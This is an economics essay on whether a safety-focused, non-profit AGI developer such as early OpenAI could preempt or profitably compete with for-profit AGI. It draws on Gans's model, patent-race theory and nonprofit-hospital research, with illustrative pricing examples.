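# Can a socially minded AI developer preempt for-profit AGI, or only compete with it afterwards?

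## The question and the assumptions behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some people who expect AGI to be dangerous would back a developer that gives up profit for safety, hoping it gets there before firms that will not. OpenAI's founders followed similar reasoning when they set it up as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. They thought a developer without a profit motive should reach AGI before for-profit firms.

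OpenAI's founders stated their bet most plainly in private. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public largely through Musk's later lawsuit. Google owned DeepMind, then the only major company explicitly trying to build AGI. A month later Altman proposed a mission, "to create the first general AI", with safety as a first-class requirement. By November, according to OpenAI (2024), he wanted bylaws that required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

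In public, OpenAI (2015) stated a milder aim. It hoped to be "a leading research institution" by the time human-level AI came within reach, one able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. It had no need to earn a financial return, and its backers had committed $1 billion. In the press release, which Conn (2015) reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI promised AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". (The copy on OpenAI's own site lacks the word "safely", but MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence with it.) Being a leading institution is an easier goal than being first, but a developer that is only among the leaders has not kept anyone else out, so it has to pursue its aim in some other way.

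*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper, calls OpenAI's reasoning "benevolent preemption". A developer believes that its rivals' safety work is worse than its own, infers that catastrophe is more likely if it does not reach AGI first, and speeds up. When several developers believe this about one another, they all speed up, and the total risk can rise even though each means well. The paper attributes the same logic to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that he wants his company at the frontier to gain leverage over the industry's safety standards. That motive is closer to OpenAI's public aim than to what Altman wrote in his emails.

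Economists have since modelled the bet, with different results. Joshua Gans concluded in *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* (2023) that a developer with such funders can neither keep harmful AGI off the market by arriving first nor reduce its use by competing with it. The journal version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), softened one part of this. In the 2023 abstract, the developer has neither the incentive nor the ability to compete effectively; in the 2025 abstract, it could do so, but at a "prohibitive financial cost". The funders' wealth therefore matters to the later version of the argument.

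In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the more conditional conclusion that a cautious entrant can improve matters "in some environments", depending on how rivals respond. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, their model implies that competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. The cautious entrant in their study is a public project, so applying the result to a philanthropic one requires further argument.

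### Terms

OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". UChicago Harris uses a looser definition, systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human levels. The economic argument rests on two weaker assumptions, that AGI has a large one-off development cost that the developer cannot recover and that it yields products many people will pay for.

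An external harm is one that falls on people who neither bought nor sold the product. If a criminal buys access to an AI system and uses it to write malware that locks a hospital's records, the hospital bears the damage. The price of the system doesn't include that damage, so a firm that considers only its profit has no reason to hold back. Gans is concerned with harm from use, which grows as more people use harmful products. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are concerned with "doom", their term for a catastrophe that becomes more likely when developers spend less on safety and that strikes everyone, including firms that stayed out of the race. A well-meaning developer can reduce harm from use by winning customers away from a harmful product, but to reduce the risk of doom it has to either be the developer that reaches AGI or change how that developer goes about it.

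From here on, a "socially minded developer" means a charity or company whose funders want to minimise harm from AGI and will give up profit to do so. Gans's socially minded developer minimises the total amount of harmful AGI in use, as long as it can pay its bills. A for-profit developer maximises profit and ignores harm to others. Both are pure types, and most real companies presumably fall somewhere between them. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, use "socially-minded" differently, to describe AI firms that weigh profit against welfare and worry about disruption to jobs.

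Each developer can sell a safe product, an unrestricted product, or both. A safe product is an AGI product with restrictions that prevent its use from doing serious harm. An unrestricted product lacks them, so some users value it more, but its use can harm others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every user values the safe product at 10, that the extra value of the unrestricted product is spread evenly across users from 0 to 4, and that serving a user costs nothing. If the safe product sells for 10 or less and the unrestricted one costs 3 more, only the quarter of users whose extra value exceeds 3 will buy the unrestricted one. If the price difference falls to 1, three-quarters will. The amount of harm therefore depends on prices as well as on which products exist.

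The break-even constraint requires a developer's revenue to cover its costs, with no continuing subsidy. Gans's funders will give up profit they could have made elsewhere or by other means, but they still want sales of the safe product to pay for its development. OpenAI went further in 2015 by promising research with no financial obligations, though by its own account it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power.

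Ex ante preemption means acting before rivals have AGI, so that they never find it worthwhile to develop or release it. Ex post competition means competing for users after a for-profit developer already has AGI. Gans assumes that others can still develop AGI after the first developer does, at considerable cost, so arriving first is not enough for preemption. Preemption succeeds only if rivals expect too little profit from entering the market to repay their development costs.

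Both models use the idea of an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party would do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, every firm may prefer a slower and safer race, but no firm finds it easy to slow down alone. When Gans concludes that a socially minded developer makes no difference, he is comparing the equilibrium with that developer to the equilibrium without it.

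### What Gans grants, and what he leaves open

Gans took up the problem in the aftermath of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then lost the struggle that followed. He did not ask whether the board had been right. In a blog post on the research, Gans, in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, explained that he wanted to know whether the original plan could have worked if everything OpenAI believed about the world were true. He therefore grants the optimist the following:

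- AGI can be developed, and its risks are real.
- A safe version is possible, and making it costs little extra.
- There are funders who will pay for safe AGI even though this does not maximise their profit.

Many people would dispute at least one of these assumptions. Some think no AGI can be safe, in which case a socially minded developer would have nothing it was willing to sell. Gans concedes such points, which makes a negative result harder to dismiss. If the plan fails even when safety costs little and funding is available, predicting better safety research or more generous donors cannot rescue it, because the model already assumes both.

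Some of Gans's assumptions do not favour the optimist, so that defence does not cover them. The break-even constraint rules out a funder who would subsidise the safe product year after year. The rival ignores external harm completely, whereas a real firm might hesitate; as UChicago Harris puts it, causing doom is "bad for business". Even the assumption that safety costs little partly hurts the optimist's case, because the for-profit developer can make the safe product too. Gans expects a for-profit developer with no competitor to sell both products and charge more for the unrestricted one, which makes AGI worth more to it than to a developer that sells only the safe one. And because safety costs so little in his account, developers don't have to choose between arriving early and building carefully. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put that choice at the centre of their model, which largely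 explains why the two papers can disagree without either containing a mistake.

Gans does not assume in advance who reaches AGI first, whether a for-profit rival then enters, what each developer charges, or whether the for-profit developer sells the safe product, the unrestricted one or both. Economists usually solve a problem like this by starting with the last stage and working backwards. The prices that two competing developers would charge determine what a late entrant could earn. The entrant compares those earnings with its development cost to decide whether to enter. Whether it would enter determines how much each developer would gain from being first, and so how much each will spend on the race. A mistaken assumption about prices in the last stage can therefore overturn the conclusion about the race.

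### Three questions in one

In his 2015 email, Altman infers in a single step that if someone other than Google gets to AGI first, the result will be good. To reach that conclusion, a funder needs answers to three questions, and a favourable answer to one does not answer the others.

*Can a socially minded developer win the race?* The answer depends partly on money and people. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new recruits, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The answer also depends on what counts as winning. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by lawyers, non-profit representatives and former OpenAI employees, points out that OpenAI's legal purpose was always to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing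 with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI can therefore fulfil its mission even if such a project builds AGI first.

A developer could reach AGI first and still see a rival release an unrestricted product the following year. OpenAI's founders discussed this risk early. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the worry applied if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, because open publication would then help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He proposed becoming less open as AGI came closer. This secrecy would raise a rival's development costs, but it would not change what the rival could earn after paying them. Sutskever also took seriously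 the possibility that safety is expensive, which Gans assumes away.

A cautious developer that loses the race to AGI may still have changed how its rivals competed, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this is how such a developer could help. A funder who considers only whether the developer will win would miss that benefit.

Gans assumes that the developer in his model stays socially minded throughout. Real organisations need capital, and the people who supply it have their own aims. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, reproduced in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, rules out organising the corporation for anyone's private gain. In 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company to attract investors, with a limit on their returns. After Microsoft and OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in 2023, the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence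 Developments in the Law* raised the possibility that OpenAI had already "drifted substantially" from its initial commitments.

Musk sued over the same change. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected his claims because he had filed them too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure.

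## Competing for users once for-profit AGI exists

Suppose a for-profit developer already has AGI, and a socially minded developer then enters the same market with a safe product. This is the last stage of the contest, so any conclusion about the race depends on it.

In his blog post, Gans explains this stage of his model in words. The arithmetic below illustrates his reasoning with the invented numbers introduced earlier, and is not part of his model. The safe product is worth 10 to everyone, and the unrestricted one is worth up to 4 more. Each user picks one product, and all revenues, profits and losses are averages per potential user.

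### One seller, two products

If a for-profit developer with no competitor sold only the unrestricted product, its best price would be 10. Everyone would buy, and it would earn 10. At a price of 11, it would lose the quarter of users whose extra value is below 1 and earn 8.25. It would earn more by selling the safe product at 10 and the unrestricted one at 12. The half of users whose extra value exceeds 2 would pay 12 and the other half would pay 10, for earnings of 11.

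Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging more to customers who value a product more. The developer can't identify those customers in advance, so it offers a restricted version and learns who they are when they turn it down.

As Gans stresses, even a firm with no competition therefore has a reason to sell safe AGI. In the example, adding the safe product cuts unrestricted use from all users to half of them, although the seller doesn't care about safety. Gans ends his post by suggesting that socially minded work might at best make safe products easier to supply, so that for-profit firms sell them for commercial reasons.

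The developer also has a reason to keep a wide price gap between its safe and unrestricted products. A user who switches from the safe product to the unrestricted one adds only the difference in price to its revenue. If the developer cut that difference from 2 to 1, the share of users paying it would rise from half to three-quarters, but the revenue from it would fall from 1 to 0.75.

### Why a safe rival doesn't help

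Now a socially minded developer enters with an equally good safe product. According to Gans, the for-profit developer will respond by selling only the unrestricted product. His post doesn't explain why, but the usual reason is that two firms selling the same thing undercut each other. If both sell the safe product, its price falls to the cost of serving a user, which is zero here. The for-profit developer can then charge only 2 for the unrestricted product, and it earns 1. If it stops selling its own safe product, the rival can charge more than zero for its version, which lets the for-profit developer charge more for the unrestricted one.

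Suppose the socially minded developer posts a price p, and the for-profit developer then chooses a price q. Users buy the unrestricted product if its extra value to them exceeds q − p, so a share (4 + p − q)/4 of them buy it. The for-profit developer's revenue is q(4 + p − q)/4, which is highest when q = (4 + p)/2. At that price, a share (4 + p)/8 of users choose the unrestricted product, and the for-profit developer earns (4 + p)²/16. These formulas hold for p between −4 and 4, where a negative p means the socially minded developer pays people to use the safe product.

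| Price of safe product | Price of unrestricted product | Share using unrestricted product | Socially minded developer's revenue | For-profit developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no rival) | 12 | 50% | n/a | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 62.5% | 0.375 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 25% | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| −4 | 0 | 0% | −4 | 0 |

A rival that charges 2 for a safe product makes matters worse, because it raises unrestricted use above the 50% the for-profit developer would have chosen on its own. The for-profit developer no longer sells a safe product, so each extra user it attracts brings in the full price of 3 rather than just a premium. It therefore accepts a smaller gap between the two prices, and more users choose the unrestricted product. Unrestricted use returns to 50% only when the safe product is free.

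However, the socially minded developer can't give its product away, because it has to recover its development cost. Its revenue never exceeds 0.5 per potential user. If its development cost is 0.375 per potential user, it has to charge 1, and 62.5% of users then choose the unrestricted product, in which case it would have done less harm by staying out. Gans says much the same in his post, where he argues that a socially minded developer that enters with high prices changes nothing, and one that prices competitively increases the amount of unrestricted AGI in use.

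The 75% figure depends on the for-profit developer withdrawing its safe product for good. If it could bring the product back after seeing a rival charge 2, it would offer the safe version at just under 2 and the unrestricted one at just under 4. It would then earn almost 3 instead of 2.25, the rival would have no customers, and half of users would choose the unrestricted product. Under either assumption, a safe rival that covers its costs can't get unrestricted use below half.

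Everyone in this example buys something, but in most markets lower prices also attract new customers. Imagine a second group of users, as large as the first, who value the safe product at only 2 and have the same range of extra values. A lone for-profit developer would still charge 10 and 12, and would sell them nothing. If a socially minded developer gives its safe product away, the price of the unrestricted one falls to 2, and half of the second group buys it along with half of the first. The number of people using each product doubles. Gans's post describes the developer's aim first as minimising harmful AGI and later as getting as much safe AGI into use as possible. Those aims conflict in this larger market, because giving the safe product away increases the use of both products.

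### What a subsidy would buy

A socially minded developer can reduce unrestricted use if it is willing to lose money on every user. That condition may explain how the two versions of Gans's paper differ. The 2023 abstract fits a developer that has to break even. In the example, such a developer can't get unrestricted use below half, and trying makes things worse. The 2025 abstract, in which Gans calls the cost "prohibitive", fits a developer that can absorb losses. Gans also wrote in 2023 that the developer "cannot preempt" for-profit AGI, but in 2025 that it "does not preempt" it because of the cost of competing afterwards.

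Paying people to use the safe product is worthwhile only if each unrestricted use does more than 4 of harm to other people, which is also the largest premium any user would pay for the unrestricted product. When the safe product is free, half of users choose it. Paying safe users 0.1 each then costs the developer about 0.05 per potential user, almost all of which goes to people who would have chosen the safe product anyway. The payment moves 1.25% of users away from the unrestricted product, so preventing each unrestricted use costs about 4.

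Preventing unrestricted use becomes more expensive as less of it remains. Cutting it from half of users to a quarter costs 1.5, or 6 per use prevented. Eliminating the last quarter costs another 2.5, or 10 per use prevented. When the harm per unrestricted use, h, is between 4 and 12, the best payment to each safe user is (h − 4)/2. Above 12, the best payment is large enough to end unrestricted use.

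Whether the cost is prohibitive thus depends on both the harm and the funders' budget. Suppose one unit is $100 a year and the market has 100 million people. Cutting unrestricted use to a quarter of users would then cost $15 billion a year, and ending it would cost $40 billion. The $1 billion that OpenAI's backers pledged in 2015 would cover less than a month of the smaller programme. If each unrestricted use did $5,000 of harm a year, the larger programme would prevent $250 billion of harm annually and would be an excellent use of money, but a funder without $40 billion a year couldn't run it.

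These figures overstate the subsidy's effect because they assume that each user picks only one product. In practice, a user could take the payment for using the safe product and also buy the unrestricted one. Users who already have the safe product will buy the unrestricted one whenever its extra value exceeds its price, however much the socially minded developer has paid them. A subsidy then achieves no more than giving the safe product away, and half of users still choose the unrestricted one.

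The figures also assume that every unrestricted use is equally harmful. A criminal who wants help writing malware presumably values the lack of restrictions more than almost anyone. Suppose the tenth of users with the highest extra value, above 3.6, do all the harm. Then cutting unrestricted use to a quarter of users would not make any of them switch. The first harmful user switches only once the payment to each safe user reaches 3.2, at a total loss of 2.88 per potential user. If most of the danger comes from a small number of determined people, even a rich funder would do badly by competing on price.

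### Testing the result

Gans opens both abstracts by saying that the paper "robustly" reaches its negative conclusion. In the example, that conclusion holds under some changes to the assumptions but not others.

Many customers, especially businesses, may prefer a safe AI system with restrictions to an unrestricted one. Suppose the extra value of the unrestricted product ranges from −2 to 2 across users, so that half would choose the safe one at equal prices. A lone for-profit developer then sells the unrestricted product to only a quarter of users. The share is still a quarter if a socially minded developer gives away a safe product. Users' caution reduces the harm, but the free product doesn't reduce it further, because the for-profit developer was already willing to sell a safe product to cautious users.

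The result changes if users prefer the socially minded developer's safe product to a for-profit rival's. With the original range of 0 to 4, suppose everyone values the socially minded developer's version at 12 instead of 10, because it works better or because they trust its maker with their data. The share choosing the unrestricted product becomes (2 + p)/8. At a price of 1, that share is 37.5%, below the 50% that a lone for-profit developer would choose, and the socially minded developer earns 0.625. It therefore reduces harm and earns money towards its development cost. The negative result depends on the for-profit developer being able to make an equally good safe product, so a real lead in quality or trust would overturn it for as long as the lead lasted.

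Unrestricted products might also cost more to provide, for instance because the seller has to handle complaints and buy insurance. If serving each unrestricted user costs c, a for-profit developer sells to a share (4 − c)/8 of users, with or without a free safe rival. Raising c from 0 to 2 therefore cuts unrestricted use from half of users to a quarter, and the higher cost accounts for all of the fall.

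Legal liability is one way to create such a cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies consider the immediate benefits of deploying AI but leave the risk of misalignment to society, unless liability or some form of pricing makes them bear it. In the example, if the law made the for-profit developer pay for all the harm done with its unrestricted product, and it had no rival, it would stop selling the product once the harm reached 4 per use. A subsidy first becomes worth paying at the same level, so full liability would remove the product before funders had any reason to spend. A safe rival could make liability less effective. If the rival charged 2, a quarter of users would still buy the unrestricted product despite liability of 4, because they would be comparing it with a more expensive alternative.

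Unlike a subsidy to safe users, liability would also give the seller a reason to turn away dangerous customers. But courts would have to trace the harm to the product, and the developer would have to be able to pay, and neither is likely in a catastrophe. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) addresses part of this problem by proposing liability high enough to put a company's leaders personally at risk, with lighter treatment for systems that are weak, narrow or low in autonomy. The proposal is meant to keep companies from developing full AGI until they can make it trustworthy and controllable.

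Reducing unrestricted use costs less when there are several for-profit sellers. If they offered equivalent unrestricted products, competition would drive the price to zero before any socially minded developer arrived, and everyone would use one of those products. The sellers would then have no margin left to cut in response to a safe rival. A socially minded developer that paid users of its safe product 1 each would win over a quarter of the market at a cost of 0.25, or 1 for each unrestricted use prevented. Against a single for-profit seller, the cheapest reduction costs 4 per use prevented. With several sellers, a small enough subsidy is worth paying however small the harm. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, move the market toward this kind of competition.

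### What hospitals suggest

Economists have studied non-profits that compete with firms, often in health care, and one of their theories gives more reason to think that a non-profit can displace for-profit competitors. Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, treat donors as investors whose return is the care provided rather than money. If a hospital receives 100 for a treatment and its donors value the treatment at 20, the hospital behaves like a for-profit one that receives 120. It treats more patients than a for-profit hospital would at the same price, and it can survive at prices that would drive a for-profit hospital out. American universities do something similar when their tuition revenue doesn't cover faculty salaries.

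The outcome depends on how many such donors there are. If non-profits can meet all the demand at a price below the lowest average cost of a for-profit firm, no for-profit firm stays in the market. If they can't, for-profit firms serve the remaining customers, and the price settles at those firms' cost. *The nonprofit sector and industry performance* (Lakdawalla and Philipson, 2006) concludes that for-profit firms therefore absorb marginal changes in such a mixed industry. When a non-profit hospital expands a little, for-profit hospitals shrink by about as much, and the price and total number of treatments stay the same.

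A socially minded AI developer would want one-for-one displacement. It happens in this theory because for-profit hospitals already charge no more than their costs and can't respond with a price cut. The theory also assumes that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals sell the same thing, and Philipson and Lakdawalla cite evidence that their prices are identical after accounting for quality. But a user who dislikes the safe AI product's restrictions would not see it as the same thing as the unrestricted one. The motives also differ, because a hospital's donors gain from every patient it treats, while the funders in Gans's model gain from a user of the safe product only if that person would otherwise have chosen the unrestricted one.

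Some evidence suggests that for-profit firms are the ones that adjust. In *Does the Profit Motive Make Jack Nimble?*, Chakravarty, Gaynor and colleagues used the same theory to predict that for-profit hospitals enter and leave markets faster than non-profit ones, and tested this on all US hospitals from 1984 to 2000. The journal version (2006) reports that falling demand raised for-profit hospitals' chance of exit more than non-profit hospitals'. AGI developers may not behave the same way. A hospital that closes saves large running costs and can sell its building, but a developer can't recover what it spent to reach AGI. It will therefore stay in the market as long as its sales cover the cost of serving users. In the example, the for-profit developer still earns something at every safe price above −4.

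The same theory gives a reason to expect few non-profits in a market like this one. *Nonprofit Production and Competition* distinguishes a firm's motives from its legal status and examines when a firm with mixed motives would choose to be a non-profit. Because non-profits can't distribute profits, a firm gives up more by choosing that status when there are large profits to be made. The predicted share of non-profits also rises with the number of firms in the industry. Data on long-term care in US states from 1989 to 1994 fit these predictions. On this theory, a market with one or two very profitable AGI developers is close to the worst case for non-profits. Some caution is warranted, because economists have no accepted theory of how non-profits behave, according to Malani, Philipson and David in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*.

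Economists' usual advice about competition also needs reconsidering when products harm outsiders. Philipson and Posner, in *Antitrust in Nonprofit Sector*, argue that altruistic firms benefit from market power just as other firms do, so promoting competition is good for society whatever the producers want. Their reasoning works when the main problem with a monopoly is that it sells too little. But when the product harms outsiders, a monopolist's lower sales protect them, even if the monopolist doesn't intend it. In the example, half of users end up with the unrestricted product when there is one for-profit seller, and all of them do when several compete.

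### Pricing by a firm with mixed motives

So far each developer has been a pure type. Lehr and Restrepo study an AI firm that wants profit but also cares about the public, and ask what it should charge. They start from Lerner's rule, a standard result about monopoly pricing:

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

Here P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number, M, that summarises the firm's motives. M is 1 for a firm that cares only about profit, and 0 for a firm that cares only about making the economy as productive as possible and so charges no more than MC. Concern for workers whose jobs the AI disrupts raises M, because a higher price slows the AI's spread, and can raise it above 1 in the short run. Concern about inequality can raise or lower M, depending on whether the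 AI competes with poorer or richer workers.

They then calculate prices for hypothetical AI systems that could each do one of 525 US occupations at half the current cost. A profit-maximising monopolist would charge about 32% more than its costs at first, and 50% more in the long run, when workers have moved to other jobs and no longer compete with it. A firm willing to give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to the wider economy would charge about 15% more than its costs at first and 20% in the long run. A firm that cared about profit and stable jobs, but not about welfare more broadly, would start above the profit-maximising price. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the most socially valuable thing an AI monopolist can do is to avoid exploiting its market power, except perhaps in the very short run. The case for cutting prices weakens when several AI suppliers compete, because competition has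 already cut them. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

For the safe product, this advice happens to match the worked example. Pricing at cost gives the most people access and the lowest unrestricted use that a socially minded developer can reach without paying people. The advice doesn't carry over to the unrestricted product. Lehr and Restrepo study wages, prices and jobs, and limit their conclusions to AI that is narrow or well aligned and carries no existential risk. None of the motives in their formula covers damage that users do to other people. If the firm also cared about that damage, it would have a reason to charge more for the product that causes it.

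That reason can lead the developer to cut unrestricted use sharply at little cost to itself. Suppose each unrestricted use causes harm of 4, and a lone developer selling both a safe and an unrestricted product treats half of that harm as its own cost. It raises the price of the unrestricted product from 12 to 13, and only a quarter of users buy it. The developer's profit falls from 11 to 10.75. An outside rival would have to lose 1.5, six times as much, to achieve the same reduction in unrestricted use. The lone developer loses little because users who abandon its unrestricted product buy its safe one instead, while the rival has to compete for users with a firm that keeps cutting its price. Ending unrestricted use altogether would cost the lone developer 1 and the rival 4. In principle, funders would therefore do better to pay the for-profit developer to withdraw the unrestricted product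 than to compete with it. This would require a contract that the developer couldn't evade and that didn't tempt other firms to develop AGI in the hope of the same payment.

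## Getting there first: when preemption would work

Competing with for-profit AGI once it exists costs a lot and achieves little, so a socially minded developer would do better to keep it off the market. To do that, the developer has to reach AGI before any for-profit rival, and every rival that could still develop AGI has to decide that doing so isn't worth the cost. Gans accepts that meeting both conditions would stop unrestricted AGI. But he expects the for-profit developer to win the race, and he thinks it would probably enter the market even if it lost.

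The worked example can show how much each step would take. From here on, revenues and development costs are totals over the products' lifetime, still averaged per potential user. "Development cost" means what a follower would pay to reach AGI at its own pace. Arriving first may cost more, depending on how hard others are racing.

### Who will pay more to be first

A lone for-profit developer earns 11 by selling both products, while a lone socially minded developer earns 10 because it sells only the safe one. Suppose for now that whoever arrives first remains the only developer. The for-profit developer would then spend up to 11 to be first, but a socially minded developer that had to recover all its spending from sales could spend only 10. This is why Gans expected the for-profit developer to win. He acknowledged that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when he wrote, but considered his prediction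 untested because nobody had developed AGI yet.

In the example, the gap is only 1 per potential user, so the socially minded developer could outbid its rival if donors gave slightly more than that and lenders advanced the rest. Winning would cut unrestricted use from half of users to none, so donors would pay about 2 for each unrestricted use prevented. Once a for-profit developer has AGI, even the cheapest reduction costs 4 per use prevented, and ending unrestricted use costs 8 per use on average. If being first keeps rivals out, preemption is a much better use of donors' money than competing afterwards.

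The reasoning goes back to a 1982 model by the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets out a simple version. A monopolist faces a challenger that can enter the market only by winning the patent on a competing product. Let V be the monopolist's profit if it wins the patent, V_I its profit if the challenger wins, and V_C the challenger's profit after winning. The monopolist will pay up to V − V_I for the patent, and the challenger will pay up to V_C. Two competing firms normally earn less between them than a monopolist would, so

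V > V_I + V_C

and the monopolist's limit is the higher one. It outbids the challenger and keeps its monopoly, even if it never uses the patent.

Neither developer in Gans's race starts out as a monopolist, but the same comparison applies, and the developer that gains more from being alone in the market outbids the other. Gilbert and Newbery counted only profits, but a socially minded developer's funders also value the harm they prevent. If each unrestricted use does h of harm to other people, winning the race is worth 10 + h/2 to these funders. That exceeds the for-profit developer's 11 when h is above 2, so they may want to win more than it does. But preventing harm brings in no revenue, so nobody will lend against it.

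A close race also uses up the profits from winning. *The timing and location of entry in growing markets* (Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2024) shows that the threat of preemption leads firms to enter too early, which reduces their profits. Data on gas stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated markets fit this prediction. In the example, a socially minded developer that spends 11 to win will owe lenders all 10 of its later revenue, leaving it no money to compete with a late entrant.

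### Why the keener developer may still lose

Unlike a losing bidder in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the loser of a real research race has still spent its money. Vickers shows that the result then depends heavily on who commits first. If the developer that values winning less has to choose its spending first, it gives up because it knows the other will outspend it, and the other can then win by spending almost nothing. If both choose at once, neither has a single best amount to spend, because the other could spend slightly more. Economists therefore model each developer as picking its spending at random. With prizes of 11 and 10, and developers that care only about money, the standard solution gives the one with the smaller prize about a 45% chance of winning, which would make Gans's for-profit developer only a slight favourite.

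Uncertainty about the research can reverse the prediction. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that when spending improves a firm's chances without guaranteeing success, an existing monopolist invests less than a challenger and wins less often. Vickers's explanation is that the monopolist keeps earning profits from its current product until someone makes the discovery, so spending more brings forward the end of those profits. The challenger has no such profits to lose. This reliably favours the challenger only when the invention is big enough to make the old product worthless. For smaller improvements, the monopolist's wish to avoid competition gives it a reason to spend more.

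AGI would presumably be a big enough invention for Reinganum's reasoning to apply. In 2015, Google had a search business that AGI might displace, whereas OpenAI had no business at all, so by that reasoning OpenAI had more reason to pursue it. Any new entrant has this advantage, including a for-profit start-up, and a socially minded developer loses it once it depends on selling today's AI products.

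Vickers doubts that uncertainty accounts for the whole disagreement. In Reinganum's model both firms choose at the same time, while Gilbert and Newbery's auction in effect lets the monopolist commit first. Gilbert and Newbery later constructed a case without uncertainty in which the challenger was still more likely to win, because both firms chose simultaneously.

Another open question is whether a developer can build up a lead. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, earlier models led to opposite conclusions because they were based on different assumptions about past research. In some, research is predictable and even a tiny lead makes a rival give up. In others, past research has no effect on the current chance of a discovery, so nobody can pull ahead and preemption is impossible.

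Vickers, partly in joint work with Christopher Harris, modelled races in which rivals respond to each other along the way. The lead needed to make a rival give up depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient and how good at research each is, and how much of the race is left. When Vickers added chance to a race with several stages, rivals spent the most when they were level. In a simpler version, won by whoever first gets a set distance ahead, both sides eased off once a gap opened, and the leader became very likely to win. If AGI research works like this, a donation does the most good while the developers are still close together.

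Harris and Vickers studied a race in which one player mainly wants to stop the other from winning, and found that this motive gives the player a strategic advantage. They had in mind a monopolist protecting its market, but the description also fits a socially minded developer whose main concern is that nobody releases unrestricted AGI. The result assumes that each side knows the other's motives and progress, and that luck plays no part. AGI developers know much less than that about one another.

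Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, raised a different objection. If the winner can sell its patent, the more efficient researcher always wins the race, whoever ends up owning the invention. For funders, this is another reason to consider paying a for-profit developer not to sell the unrestricted product. That would cost just over 1, the same as outbidding it with an equally skilled developer, but the funders wouldn't have to finance the other 10 or match the for-profit developer's skill. If their own developer needed to spend 2 more to reach AGI by the same date, outbidding would cost 3.

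Gilbert and Newbery replied that a less efficient firm could instead buy the better researchers and equipment before the race. Vickers mostly agreed with them, partly because he thought competition authorities were unlikely to allow a patent sale that created a monopoly. The authorities might be more willing to allow a deal to withhold a dangerous product.

### Racing against a public laboratory

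*Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) compares a race between two for-profit firms with a race between a for-profit firm and a public one that tries to maximise society's welfare. When the winner takes everything, two for-profit firms spend too much, because each counts the whole prize as its gain and ignores what the other loses. Both firms invest less when one of them is public. The invention then arrives later on average, but society is better off because the firms duplicate less work.

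Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006), in *R&D competition between public and private sectors*, studied the same kind of race. Bontems and Vercammen (2006), in *Public regulation of R&D racings*, summarise this literature as finding that a public firm raises welfare by slowing the race down. They point out that both studies assume society gains equally whoever wins. Funders create a socially minded AI developer because they believe society's gain depends on who wins.

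Bontems and Vercammen also drop this assumption. In their model, a for-profit winner charges a monopoly price, while a public winner charges a competitive one. The public firm invests especially heavily when monopoly pricing would do a lot of damage, or when the invention would lead to further inventions whose benefits its owner can't capture. The model doesn't include products that harm outsiders, but one can add such harm to its equations.

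Suppose research costs are such that a lone for-profit laboratory would choose a 50% chance of success. Two competing for-profit laboratories would choose 40% each. Now replace one of them with a public laboratory, and let a public success be worth as much to society as a for-profit success is to its owner:

| Value to society of a for-profit success | Public laboratory's chance | For-profit laboratory's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
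|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a public success | 29% | 43% | 59% |
| Zero, because harm cancels the benefit | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| As bad as a public success is good | 50% | 37.5% | 69% |

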